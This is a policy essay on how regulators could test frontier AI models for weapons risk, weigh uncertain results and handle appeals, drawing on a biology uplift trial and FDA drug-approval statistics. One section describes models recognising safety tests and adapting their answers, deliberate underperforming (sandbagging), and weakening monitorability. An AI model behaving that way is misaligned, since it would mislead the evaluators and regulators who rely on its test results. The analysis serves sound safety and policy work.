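*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public uplift trial in a biology laboratory, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. The 76 people in the control group could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but had no authority over its design.

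Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory builds a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to measure small volumes of liquid, grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a virus of a kind used in gene therapy, and measure RNA. They received goals instead of instructions and had to work out which materials they needed. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks, which were growing the cells, assembling the DNA and producing the virus.

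| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio of success rates | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | 0.025 |

The P value is the probability of an advantage at least this large for the AI group if AI made no difference. By convention, a result is significant if its P value is below 0.05. Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks, so the main result is not significant. The result for regular attenders is significant, but it is one of many comparisons and leaves out everyone who dropped out or missed too many sessions.

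The trial found no significant difference, but that does not rule out a real effect. The confidence interval runs from a cut of about three-quarters in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase. Other results in the trial lean towards a modest benefit. The AI group had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues also built a statistical model that pooled all the tasks. It put the effect on a typical task at 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

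The trial was too small for such low success rates. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, and about 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. At the control group's observed success rate, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

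A trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, and about 1,800 for a rise from 1% to 2%, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. The harder a weapon is to make, the fewer novices will succeed with or without AI, and the larger a trial has to be to show whether AI matters.

A regulator can calculate how reassuring such a result is. Suppose officials think it equally likely that AI doubles a novice's odds of success and that it has no effect. If AI has no effect, a trial like this one will show no significant difference about 95% of the time. If AI doubles the odds, the trial will still show no significant difference 64% of the time. By Bayes' rule, officials who know only that the difference was not significant should lower their estimate of the probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%. If they were instead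 weighing a tripling against no effect, their estimate would fall from 50% to 22%.

A real attacker might also do better than the trial's participants and use better models. Forty percent of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work, and much more capable models have appeared since. But the participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, all of which would make real weapons work harder. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

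### Why a dangerous model can pass

Getting a model's best performance, which testers call elicitation, takes skill and persistence. Poor prompts, missing tools or too few attempts can all make a model look weaker than it is. If a model succeeds at an attack in 1% of attempts, a tester who tries ten times has a 90% chance of seeing no success at all. An attacker who tries 500 times has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

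Refusals also lower scores, because a model that declines to answer a question about pathogens gets no marks even if it knows the answer. Anthropic therefore ran several of its biology tests on a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, which lacks the training to refuse harmful requests. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed, though Anthropic does not think this changed its conclusions. A regulator with access only to the public version could mistake good safeguards for low capability, and its estimate of the danger would be too low once someone found a way around those safeguards.

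A passing result can also become outdated once users connect the model to better tools. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can strengthen a particular skill or remove refusals. Anyone who can download a model's weights can fine-tune it, so a test of the original version does not cover every version the public can use.

Better software could reveal more of the capability that a model already has. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of biology exercises with its November model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Teams ran into significant operational problems that came from the product and its tools, and not necessarily from the model. Fixing these problems might improve the teams' results without changing the model.

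According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, and a model that notices may give the answers its evaluators expect. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

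A model's ability to recognize that it is being tested matters most in tests of how it chooses to behave, such as whether it would sabotage its user's work. A model could distort a test of what it can do only by underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored the use of Mythos 5.1 inside the company, but this is reassuring only to the extent that the monitoring would have caught it. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, an AISI study, that many of the properties that let overseers catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

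Adding more questions of the same kind would reduce random error, but it would not solve this problem, because a model that recognises one artificial test will probably recognise others like it.

### Why a safe model can fail

A model can score well from memory if test questions or their answers leak into its training data, as OpenAI's testers feared with Astra. Suppose a model can solve 40% of a 100-question test by ability alone but has memorised the answers to 30 of the questions. It will get those 30 right and about 28 of the other 70, scoring about 58%. If the threshold is 50%, the leak alone causes a false positive. The training data for Mythos 5.1 runs to June 2026, so any test published before then could be in it.

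The test tasks may also be easier than real ones. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 without its safeguards could run an online influence campaign, and the score fell in the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. But the targets were simulated people, and the test seemed too easy to distinguish between strong models. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, but a regulator that applied the threshold mechanically would have judged the model dangerous.

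The laboratory trial showed a similar gap in biology. Leading models outperform experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, but the novices who had those models rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. For DNA assembly, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Hong and colleagues suggest that a novice would miss mistakes that an expert would notice, so a written test may overstate how much a model can help a novice.

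A score can also look alarming because nobody has compared it with the scores of existing tools. Mythos 5.1 more than doubled the human experts' average on the virology test, but Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, scored 0.55, which is 0.03 less. If Opus 5 is already on the market, restricting the newer model because of this test would protect almost nobody. Even a controlled trial can use the wrong baseline. The control group in the 2025 trial had no AI, so the trial estimated how much AI helps people who already have the internet. A regulator deciding on a new model needs to know how much more it helps than older models do.

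Running many tests raises the risk of a false alarm. If a regulator runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of flagging a safe model, and restricts any model that fails at least one, it will restrict 64% of safe models. To keep the overall rate at 5%, each test would need a false positive rate of about 0.26%. Requiring stronger evidence before flagging a model would lower the rate, but each test would then miss more of the models that are dangerous.

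### When a developer cannot rule danger out

Developers often deal with this uncertainty through precautionary classification, placing a model in a higher danger category because they cannot show that it belongs in the lower one. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company first did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The model did clearly better than its predecessor on some tests related to weapons, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tried. Anthropic could not rule out that the model crossed its threshold, though it had not determined that it did. The company added filters against biological weapons requests and stronger protection against theft of the weights, and reserved the right to remove these measures if further work showed that the model was below the threshold.

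The phrase "cannot rule out" shifts the burden of proof to whoever wants the lighter treatment. Suppose a government had restricted Opus 4, one of the models available in the 2025 laboratory trial, and Anthropic had submitted the trial as evidence on appeal. Officials would lose if they had to show that models like Opus 4 make novices substantially more likely to succeed, because the trial did not show this. But if Anthropic had to rule out a doubling of the success rate, it would lose, because the confidence interval extends to 2.62.

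The burden of proof also affects how carefully a developer tests. If officials must prove danger, a developer benefits from small trials and half-hearted elicitation, since inconclusive results lead to release. A developer that must rule danger out has a reason to pay for large trials and thorough testing. This is a strong argument for putting the burden on the developer, which has the model and usually the money. But no trial can exclude every possible effect, so the rule has to state how large an effect the developer must exclude, or officials can always ask for a bigger trial.

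A developer's caution about one model can also affect how it treats the next. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was difficult to be fully confident whether Mythos 5.1 had reached the lower of its two weapons thresholds. It applied the protections anyway, partly because the model was generally more capable than earlier ones that it had "conservatively treated" as having reached the threshold. It added that it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold when the matching protections are already in place. This is sensible for a company adding filters to its own product. But if a government carried restrictions over in the same way, a developer could have a new model restricted because of an unresolved doubt about an old one.

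Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. It cited the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. The company was somewhat uncertain about this conclusion and still restricted access to some of the model's biology research capabilities.

Anthropic came to the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2, which it released on 9 November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But they never rated a team's report above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how new its ideas were.

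Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees with the decision but doubts the method behind it. The scores rise a little with each model, and he is not convinced that this kind of testing would reveal a sudden jump in advance. He also asks what higher score would have triggered the threshold. This matters for appeals because, if nobody has said beforehand what result would cross the line, neither a developer nor a critic can show that the tests contradict the decision. Anthropic has moved further from fixed lines. Since February 2026, its policy has put less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on overall risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of an earlier system card.

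### What an appeal body could recheck

An appeal body could start by running the disputed test again. AI models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can pass a task once and fail it the next time. Testers control the random choices with a number called a seed. Repeating the test with the original seed and settings can help show whether the first laboratory reported its result correctly, while repeating it with many new seeds shows whether that result was luck. On the DNA design test, Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for one pathogen out of ten. If the ten are treated as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 0.3% to 45%.

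The body could also check the error bars, the margins of random error around a score. For a score s from n independent pass-or-fail attempts, the 95% margin is roughly

1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n).

Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on a long virology task on which Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. If that score came from 100 attempts, the margin of error would be about 0.08 either way, too wide to say with confidence whether the model's true score is above 0.80. Shrinking the margin to 0.01 would take nearly 6,000 attempts. When a score is this close to a threshold, the outcome of the case depends on which side bears the burden of proof.

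Error bars cover only random error, so the body would also have to examine how the testers built and marked the test. When Anthropic recently updated its version of the virology test, Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, but with a threshold of 0.57, the update would have reversed the classification of both models. New questions would test whether the old ones had leaked, and running older models on the same questions would show how much risk the new model adds.

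All of this requires access to the right model. Developers test several versions during training, and some of the published scores for Mythos 5.1 come from an earlier, helpful-only version. An appeal body would need the version that produced the disputed result, the version the developer wants to release, and full records of the original runs. To recheck a jailbreak report, like the one that apparently led to the American order of June 2026, it would also need the exact prompts and the safeguards in place at the time.

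Some evidence takes too long to reproduce during an appeal. A computer can repeat a question set quickly, and new experts can rate old red-teaming transcripts without knowing the first panel's scores. But the laboratory trial took eight weeks to run, and its results came out almost six months after the last session. Repeating it would take far longer than the 142 days within which an appeal was worthwhile in the earlier example.

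Outside review of a developer's danger assessment has some precedent. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that deals with automated research. It published its review of the original text alongside a second review that anticipated Anthropic's changes, with an appendix on the differences. An appeal body could keep a similar record, so that readers can see whether a decision changed because of new evidence or a new interpretation of existing evidence.

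No outside body can yet check the test results in the American review. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the June executive order for letting the Director of the National Security Agency both set the classified standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models independently, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers. They could rerun a classified test that a developer is not allowed to see. They would be less independent of the government than of developers, because they already work under contract to the Department of Defense, which includes the National Security Agency.

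## Statistical studies of drug approval: the measured cost of each error

Governments have reviewed too few AI models for anyone to measure how often they misjudge one. By contrast, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved more than a thousand new drugs since 1950, and researchers have followed many of them for years afterwards. Their studies give rough figures for the harm from withholding useful drugs and the harm from approving bad ones.

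### The cost of too much caution

Until 1962, American companies had to show that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. After the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which also required companies to prove that a drug was effective. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the first serious cost-benefit study of the change. By his count, companies introduced an average of 42 drugs with a new active compound each year from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

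Peltzman concluded that the fall in new drugs deprived patients of some effective ones, because ineffective drugs were as common among new medicines after the amendments as before them. According to a sympathetic summary in Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), he estimated that the amendments doubled the cost of developing a drug. He put the net cost in preventable sickness and death at $300 million to $400 million a year.

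Economists soon began debating Peltzman's estimates in print, starting with a comment by McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. A 1977 essay hosted by the Cato Institute describes the policy community's response to such estimates as "exceedingly chilly". A comparison of two periods can't isolate the effect of a law. Companies may have been running out of easy discoveries, and thalidomide would have made them more careful even without the law. Peltzman also valued drugs by what buyers would pay for them, although Congress had acted because patients and doctors often could not tell whether a drug worked. A few years without another disaster like thalidomide are weak evidence of how much preventing one is worth.

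Comparisons between countries avoid part of the first problem, because British and American companies drew on the same science. The clinical pharmacologist William Wardell compared when new medicines reached doctors in Britain and the United States, and popularised the term "drug lag" for the later arrival of many of them in America. Other researchers then used the British industry as a control group to separate the effect of the 1962 law from a worldwide decline in new drugs. But a lag can also protect people. Most American families escaped thalidomide because the FDA had not yet approved it when the injuries became known in Europe.

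The FDA's median review time fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to 9.9 months in the decade to 2022, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*. KQED reported that Yale researchers have found the FDA approves drugs faster than its European counterpart. These figures leave out the years of trials before a company applies, which are also part of the delay caused by a strict standard.

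Delay can still forfeit large benefits. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a work of advocacy arguing that the FDA does more harm than good, also cites off-label prescribing, in which doctors use an approved drug for a condition the FDA has not reviewed it for. But every drug prescribed off-label has already passed a safety review for some other use, so the practice is weak evidence of what would happen without any review.

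### Harm that appears after approval

The best-known count of safety problems after approval is *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017). It covers all 222 new drugs and biological medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, followed for a median of 11.7 years. For 71 of them (32%), a new safety problem led to a withdrawal, a boxed warning (the most serious kind on an American drug label) or an FDA safety communication. The first such event came a median of 4.2 years after approval.

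Problems take this long to appear partly because trials are small. KQED reports that most of the main trials behind approvals had fewer than 1,000 patients and lasted six months or less. A trial that gives a drug to 500 people has a 90% chance of missing a reaction that kills one patient in 5,000. If a million people then take the drug, about 200 will die from that reaction.

A drug counted in the 32% was not necessarily approved by mistake, since a boxed warning may mean only that doctors should avoid the drug for certain patients. Most of these drugs stayed on sale, and three of the 222, or 1.4%, were withdrawn for safety reasons. The rate also depends heavily on what researchers count. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports that 36 of 52 cancer drugs, or 69%, had some later safety action, but that count includes new entries in the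 ordinary warnings section of the label, which 33 of the 36 had. The FDA had approved these drugs early, on less complete evidence, yet only two left the market over safety.

Even the withdrawal rate doesn't show how good the FDA is at spotting dangerous drugs, because that also depends on how many dangerous drugs it rejected. In the earlier example of 1,000 AI models, only 0.6% of the models that passed the test were dangerous, although the test missed one dangerous model in ten. A low rate of trouble after release can mean that companies submitted few dangerous products.

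Congress strengthened monitoring in 2007 by letting the FDA order companies to study a drug after approval. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) compared 560 drugs approved before or after the change took effect. The FDA took a safety action within five years for 20.7% of the earlier drugs and 14.4% of the later ones, a difference that could be due to chance. When it did act within five years, the median wait fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. The study cannot show that the law caused this, but the result is consistent with better monitoring helping the FDA find mistakes sooner. Withdrawals were again rare, at 1.4% of all drugs in the study, according to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*.

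### Decisions made against a deadline

The 1992 reform let the FDA collect fees from drug companies and spend them on reviewers. In return, the agency had to complete nine in ten reviews on time or risk losing the money. The deadline was six months for priority drugs and 12 months for others, and Congress cut the 12 months to ten in 1997. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, reported that approvals bunched just before these deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems later.

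Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues later published a larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012). They used data on 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 to calculate the chance that the FDA would approve a drug in a given month if it had not already done so. Under the six-month deadline, that chance was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and nearly twelve times as high as in the eighth. There was no such peak before the deadlines were introduced.

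Carpenter and colleagues then examined 337 drugs that companies submitted after the reform. Compared with the other drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new boxed warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Withdrawals are rare, so the second figure is probably imprecise. The researchers suspect that deadlines do the most harm to the final stage of review, when officials settle the label and the plan for managing risks.

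Drugs that are hard to evaluate also tend to take longer to review, so some of these drugs might have caused safety problems however long the FDA had spent on them. FDA staff disputed the 2008 findings, and a later study also questioned how robust they were. But Downing and colleagues found a weaker version of the same pattern in their own sample, where drugs approved near a deadline had 1.9 times as many safety events (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05).

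Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, studied approvals around dates unrelated to how hard a drug is to review. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, regulators gave 18.6% of their approvals in December, more than double the average for other months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month, before Thanksgiving in the United States, and before the Lunar New Year in Asia. Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs. In the American data, a December due date was not itself associated with more reports, which suggests that companies were not timing their weakest applications for a busy month.

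Cohen and colleagues estimate that the December rush to approve drugs causes 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year. The lower figure starts with 77 December approvals a year and about 1,200 adverse reaction reports per drug. An extra 20% adds roughly 18,500 reports, of which 7.6% involve a death. But a report does not prove that the drug caused the harm, and the calculation leaves out the patients whom faster approval helped. If regulators were too strict to begin with, the rush might have done more good than harm.

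This evidence bears on proposals to give officials a fixed period, such as 30 days, to review each AI model. Many decisions would probably come in the last few days. If half did, and haste explained all of the difference that Downing and colleagues found, the deadline would raise the number of safety problems by 45%. That is a high estimate for drugs, but 30 days is only about a sixth of the FDA's shortest deadline. The eight-week laboratory trial with novices would not fit into 30 days.

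The rule for what happens on day 31, if the agency still hasn't decided, matters as much as the length of the review period. When the FDA misses a deadline, the drug stays off the market until the agency decides. If an AI model could go on sale automatically at the deadline, it would be released even when the review was unfinished because the model looked worrying. But a slow agency could block a safe model without ever making a case against it if the restriction continued indefinitely.

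A better rule would let officials clear easy cases early and extend hard ones once, with written reasons and a new date. Downing and colleagues found less than half as many safety events among drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days, probably because many were clear-cut cases, so speed does not seem harmful in itself. Cohen and colleagues also suggest a "holding tank", in which regulators recheck approvals from busy periods before making them final. An AI regulator could do the same with models it cleared in the last days of a review, and this would be most useful before a developer publishes the weights.

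### How the threshold could vary with the disease

Drug trials are customarily designed so that a drug that does nothing has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) asked what limit would do patients the least harm. In their statistical terms, a "positive" is a finding that the drug works, whereas a positive test of an AI model is a finding of danger.

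| Mistake | Name in drug statistics | Equivalent mistake with an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a useless drug | False positive, or Type I error | False negative: releasing a dangerous model |
| Rejecting a useful drug | False negative, or Type II error | False positive: restricting a safe model |

Suppose N patients have a disease and a trial gives the new drug to n people and a placebo or existing treatment to another n. Let c₁ be the harm to a patient from the side effects of a useless drug, and c₂ the harm to a patient from going without a useful one. The trial passes a useless drug with probability α and fails a useful one with probability β. If p₀ and p₁ are the chances, before the trial, that the drug is useless or useful, the expected harm is

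p₀ × c₁ × (Nα + n) + p₁ × c₂ × N × (β + γn).

The first part covers the harm a useless drug does to the n people who take it in the trial and, if it is approved, to everyone who takes it afterwards. The second covers a useful drug, which patients never get if it fails the trial and get late if it passes. Montazerhodjat and Lo set γ, the share of the drug's total benefit lost to delay for each extra person in the treatment group, at 0.00004. Patients therefore lose 4% of the benefit while waiting for a trial with 1,000 people in each group. The regulator chooses the trial size and pass mark that minimize the sum of the two parts.

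To estimate c₂, they added a disease's deaths to its years lived with disability, weighted by severity, and divided the sum by the total number of deaths and cases. The result runs from 0 for no loss of health to 1 for death. The same method gave a value of 0.07 for the side effects of medical treatment, and they used this value as c₁ for every disease.

Once the trial is over, the regulator should use the formula given earlier for AI models and approve the drug if the probability that it works exceeds c₁ / (c₁ + c₂). The last column of the table gives the result for five of the 25 diseases that Montazerhodjat and Lo analysed.

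| Disease | Severity (c₂) | Patients per group | Best chance of passing a useless drug | Probability of working needed for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% | 9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% | 13% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% | 21% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2,087 | 2.8% | 41% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% | 58% |

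In this analysis, the customary 2.5% threshold is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and about twice as lenient as it should be for prostate cancer. The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives optimal thresholds of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

If 100 useful and 100 useless drugs for pancreatic cancer were tested, a customary trial that fails 10% of useful drugs would reject 10 useful drugs and pass 2.5 useless ones. Weighted by severity, these errors would cause about 7.3 units of harm, nearly all of it from the rejections. The trial that Montazerhodjat and Lo recommend would pass about 28 useless drugs but reject only 1.2 useful ones, causing about 2.8 units of harm. By the same reasoning, the customary trial makes sense only if approving a useless drug is three times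 as harmful as rejecting a useful one.

These results depend on several strong assumptions. Montazerhodjat and Lo gave every drug a 50% chance of working before the trial. If the chance is 60% for pancreatic cancer, the best trial would pass 51.2% of useless drugs. They also assumed that a drug has either one fixed benefit or none, and that a useless drug does only the average amount of harm. If its side effects were ten times as bad, a pancreatic cancer drug would need about a 50% probability of working to be approved, instead of 9%. Finally, they assumed that the mix of drugs stays the same however lenient the regulator becomes. But companies that knew a useless drug had a 28% chance of passing would test more doubtful drugs, which would lower the starting probability of 50%.

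The FDA now has draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine trial results with prior evidence. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) explains that the guidance gives companies more flexibility but requires them to evaluate a trial's design more thoroughly in advance and make their analysis reproducible. An AI regulator that varied its threshold would similarly have to publish its estimates of error costs before seeing a model's results. Otherwise, it could choose whichever estimates supported the decision it wanted.

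### Visible and invisible victims

Many critics of the FDA attribute its caution to the way the public assigns blame. When an approved drug kills people, the victims can be identified and their families can testify before Congress, but nobody knows which patients would have lived if officials had approved a life-saving drug sooner. The critics argue that an official who wants to keep their job will therefore ask for more evidence than patients' interests justify.

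Carpenter's alternative account is based on reputation. An agency's power depends on what doctors, patients, companies and politicians think of its competence, so it has reason to fear both kinds of mistake. Carpenter and colleagues argue that a deadline makes the agency weigh its long-term reputation for sound judgement against its short-term reputation for acting promptly. Missing the deadline brings a certain and immediate penalty, while a bad approval may do no damage for years, if ever. Victims of delay can also make themselves visible, and organised patient groups were among the intended beneficiaries of the 1992 deadlines.

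The two accounts differ on what officials will do under pressure. If fear of blame dominated, a rushed official would reject the drug or put off the decision. Cohen and colleagues instead found a surge of approvals before deadlines. They suggest that an approval counts as output at once, while the harm takes years to appear. Companies and patients also protest against rejections straight away. The surge fits the reputation account better, but rejections might surge before deadlines too. Cohen and colleagues could not observe when regulators turned drugs down, and Carpenter and colleagues left rejected drugs out of their sample.

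The large fall in review times after 1992 also suggests that the FDA's caution depended on its incentives and staffing. An AI regulator could face more pressure to approve than the FDA does, because a large developer with a blocked model is far more visible than a patient who never hears of an unapproved drug. But it could also have more reason to be cautious, since an attack on a hospital would draw more attention than a drug's side effect.

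### Where drugs and AI models differ

A bad drug harms patients one at a time, so the early cases can serve as a warning. If a drug kills one in 5,000 of the people who take it, regulators may notice after 20 deaths and prevent the next 180. Misuse of an AI model for fraud or minor hacking could build up in the same way, but a pandemic or a power grid failure would be a single event. Suppose each of ten similar models has a 1% chance of causing such a catastrophe during its year on the market. There is about a 90% chance that none of them will, and seeing no catastrophe would hardly change a regulator's estimate of the risk. Close monitoring after release seems to have helped the FDA find problems sooner, but it offers much less protection against harm that comes in a single event.

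The FDA can also take a drug off the market, and patients will eventually run out of it. A regulator cannot withdraw a model this way once its weights are public. Releasing early and reviewing again later is therefore a reasonable policy for many drugs, but a poor one for a downloadable model that might cause a catastrophe.

A drug's harms and benefits fall mostly on the same people, who can decide with their doctors whether to take the risk. This makes a 28% chance of approving a useless drug defensible for pancreatic cancer, since the patients who bear the side effects are the ones who would otherwise die. The victims of an AI-assisted attack haven't made that choice, so a regulator can't assume they would accept the same odds as the model's users, even if the total benefits exceed the total harm.

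## Appeal records in drug regulation

Companies have contested drug refusals for decades, so the record of appeals is much longer for medicines than for AI models. In the United States, a company appeals up the FDA's management chain, while in the European Union it asks the committee that refused the drug to re-examine its decision. Both systems bar new trial results from the appeal itself, and companies in both often get less than a full reversal.

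### The American route

When the FDA decides that it cannot approve a drug application in its present form, it sends the company a complete response letter listing the deficiencies. According to preliminary data in the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*, the agency approved on the first attempt 76% of priority applications and 68% of standard ones filed in fiscal year 2024. Most companies that receive this letter probably try to fix the deficiencies instead of appealing. In fiscal year 2025, the agency received 56 resubmitted applications and issued seven responses in formal disputes.

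| Step | Who decides | New evidence allowed? | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resubmission | The original reviewers | Yes | Two months for minor changes, six for major ones |
| Meeting about the letter | Nobody; the two sides discuss what is missing | Not applicable | Within 30 days of the request |
| Formal dispute resolution | A manager one level above the last decision | No | 30 days for each response |
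| Advisory committee, during a dispute | Outside experts advise and the manager decides | No | 30 days after the committee meets |
| Formal hearing | The FDA Commissioner | Yes | No fixed limit |
| Court | Federal judges | Rarely | No fixed limit |

The formal dispute procedure is based on a general regulation, 21 CFR 10.75, which lets companies ask an official's supervisor to review a decision. Under the FDA's *Formal Dispute Resolution* (2017), the company must first ask the original reviewers to reconsider. If they refuse, it can appeal to each higher level of management in turn, up to the head of the drug centre. It can then ask the Commissioner to review the decision, but the Commissioner may decline.

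A manager can meet the 30-day limit with an interim response, such as a question or a request for a meeting, and then has another 30 days once the answer arrives or the meeting ends. If the manager consults an advisory committee, the company may have to wait months for a place on its agenda, and the committee's advice isn't binding.

The ban on new evidence covers even a new analysis of old data, because the first official might have decided differently after seeing it. The company must send such material back to the original reviewers. This limits the appeal to whether the decision was right on the evidence available at the time, and stops companies from saving their best arguments for more senior officials.

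An AI regulator that copied this rule would exclude independent retests, the most useful kind of appeal when the first test was unreliable. It would also send a developer that had fixed a jailbreak back to the officials who restricted its model. That might be reasonable if the officials answered within days, but even the FDA's faster track for resubmissions takes two months.

Formal FDA hearings are rare. *Formal Dispute Resolution and the Food and Drug Administration* (Golden, 2020) describes hearings that lasted months or years. The FDA has also twice convened a board of scientists to hear a dispute, once over the sweetener aspartame, whose approval took eight years, and once over the contraceptive Depo-Provera.

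Courts rarely rule on the science. In August 2025, a federal appeals court set aside the FDA's refusal to approve Vanda Pharmaceuticals' sleep drug Hetlioz for jet lag, because the agency had denied the company a hearing. The ruling came six years after the first refusal and sent the matter back to the FDA without deciding whether the drug worked. A company also cannot easily save time by appealing within the FDA and suing it at once. The FDA declined to take up a dispute from the drug maker Amgen while Amgen was suing it over the same issue.

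### How often American appeals succeed

From 2003 to 2014, the FDA's drug centre accepted 81% of the appeals it received, according to agency figures that Golden reports. It turned away most of the others because the company had included new information or had not first asked the reviewers to reconsider. It granted 23 (16%) of the 140 appeals it accepted and reviewed.

The success rate seems to have fallen over that period. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that the centre granted 5 appeals and denied 55 in fiscal years 2011 to 2014. If both counts use the same definitions, it had granted 18 of 80 appeals in the earlier years.

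Only one of the 29 appeals that challenged the outcome of an earlier appeal led to a complete reversal. The median response time was 30 days for disputes that stopped after one level, 211 days for those that went to two and 256 days for those that went to three. A typical one-level appeal would fall within the 142-day limit for a worthwhile appeal in the earlier AI example, but a typical two-level appeal would exceed it.

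These figures don't measure how often the FDA wrongly refuses drugs. A 16% success rate could mean that the first reviewers are usually right or that managers are reluctant to overrule their staff. Companies with strong cases may also have settled them informally, leaving the weaker ones for the formal process.

Some "denied" appeals also gave the company much of what it wanted. In *Formal Dispute Resolution*, a reply to the FDA's figures, Torrente and Kaur (2018) describe three drugs whose makers they represented. For two of them, the reviewers had asked for another large trial. The senior office denied the appeals but suggested that an advisory committee look at the existing data. The committee voted in favour each time, and the FDA approved both drugs without the extra trial. In the third case, the company and the reviewers disagreed about how to handle missing data. The senior office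 rejected both methods and proposed its own, which produced a statistically significant result and led to approval.

The lawyers Torrente and Kaur worked on disputes with the FDA over nine products from 2015 to 2018. They believe the FDA would count these as 12 appeals, of which it granted three. By their count, seven of the nine companies won an easier path to approval. They sell this service and turn down cases they expect to lose, so 78% is not a fair estimate of the average company's chance of success. However, *If At First You Don't Succeed, Try Dispute Resolution*, in the trade publication Pink Sheet, found that many companies get useful clarity from appeals that the FDA does not grant in full. An AI regulator should therefore separately record partial changes, such as a narrower restriction or a shorter list of required tests.

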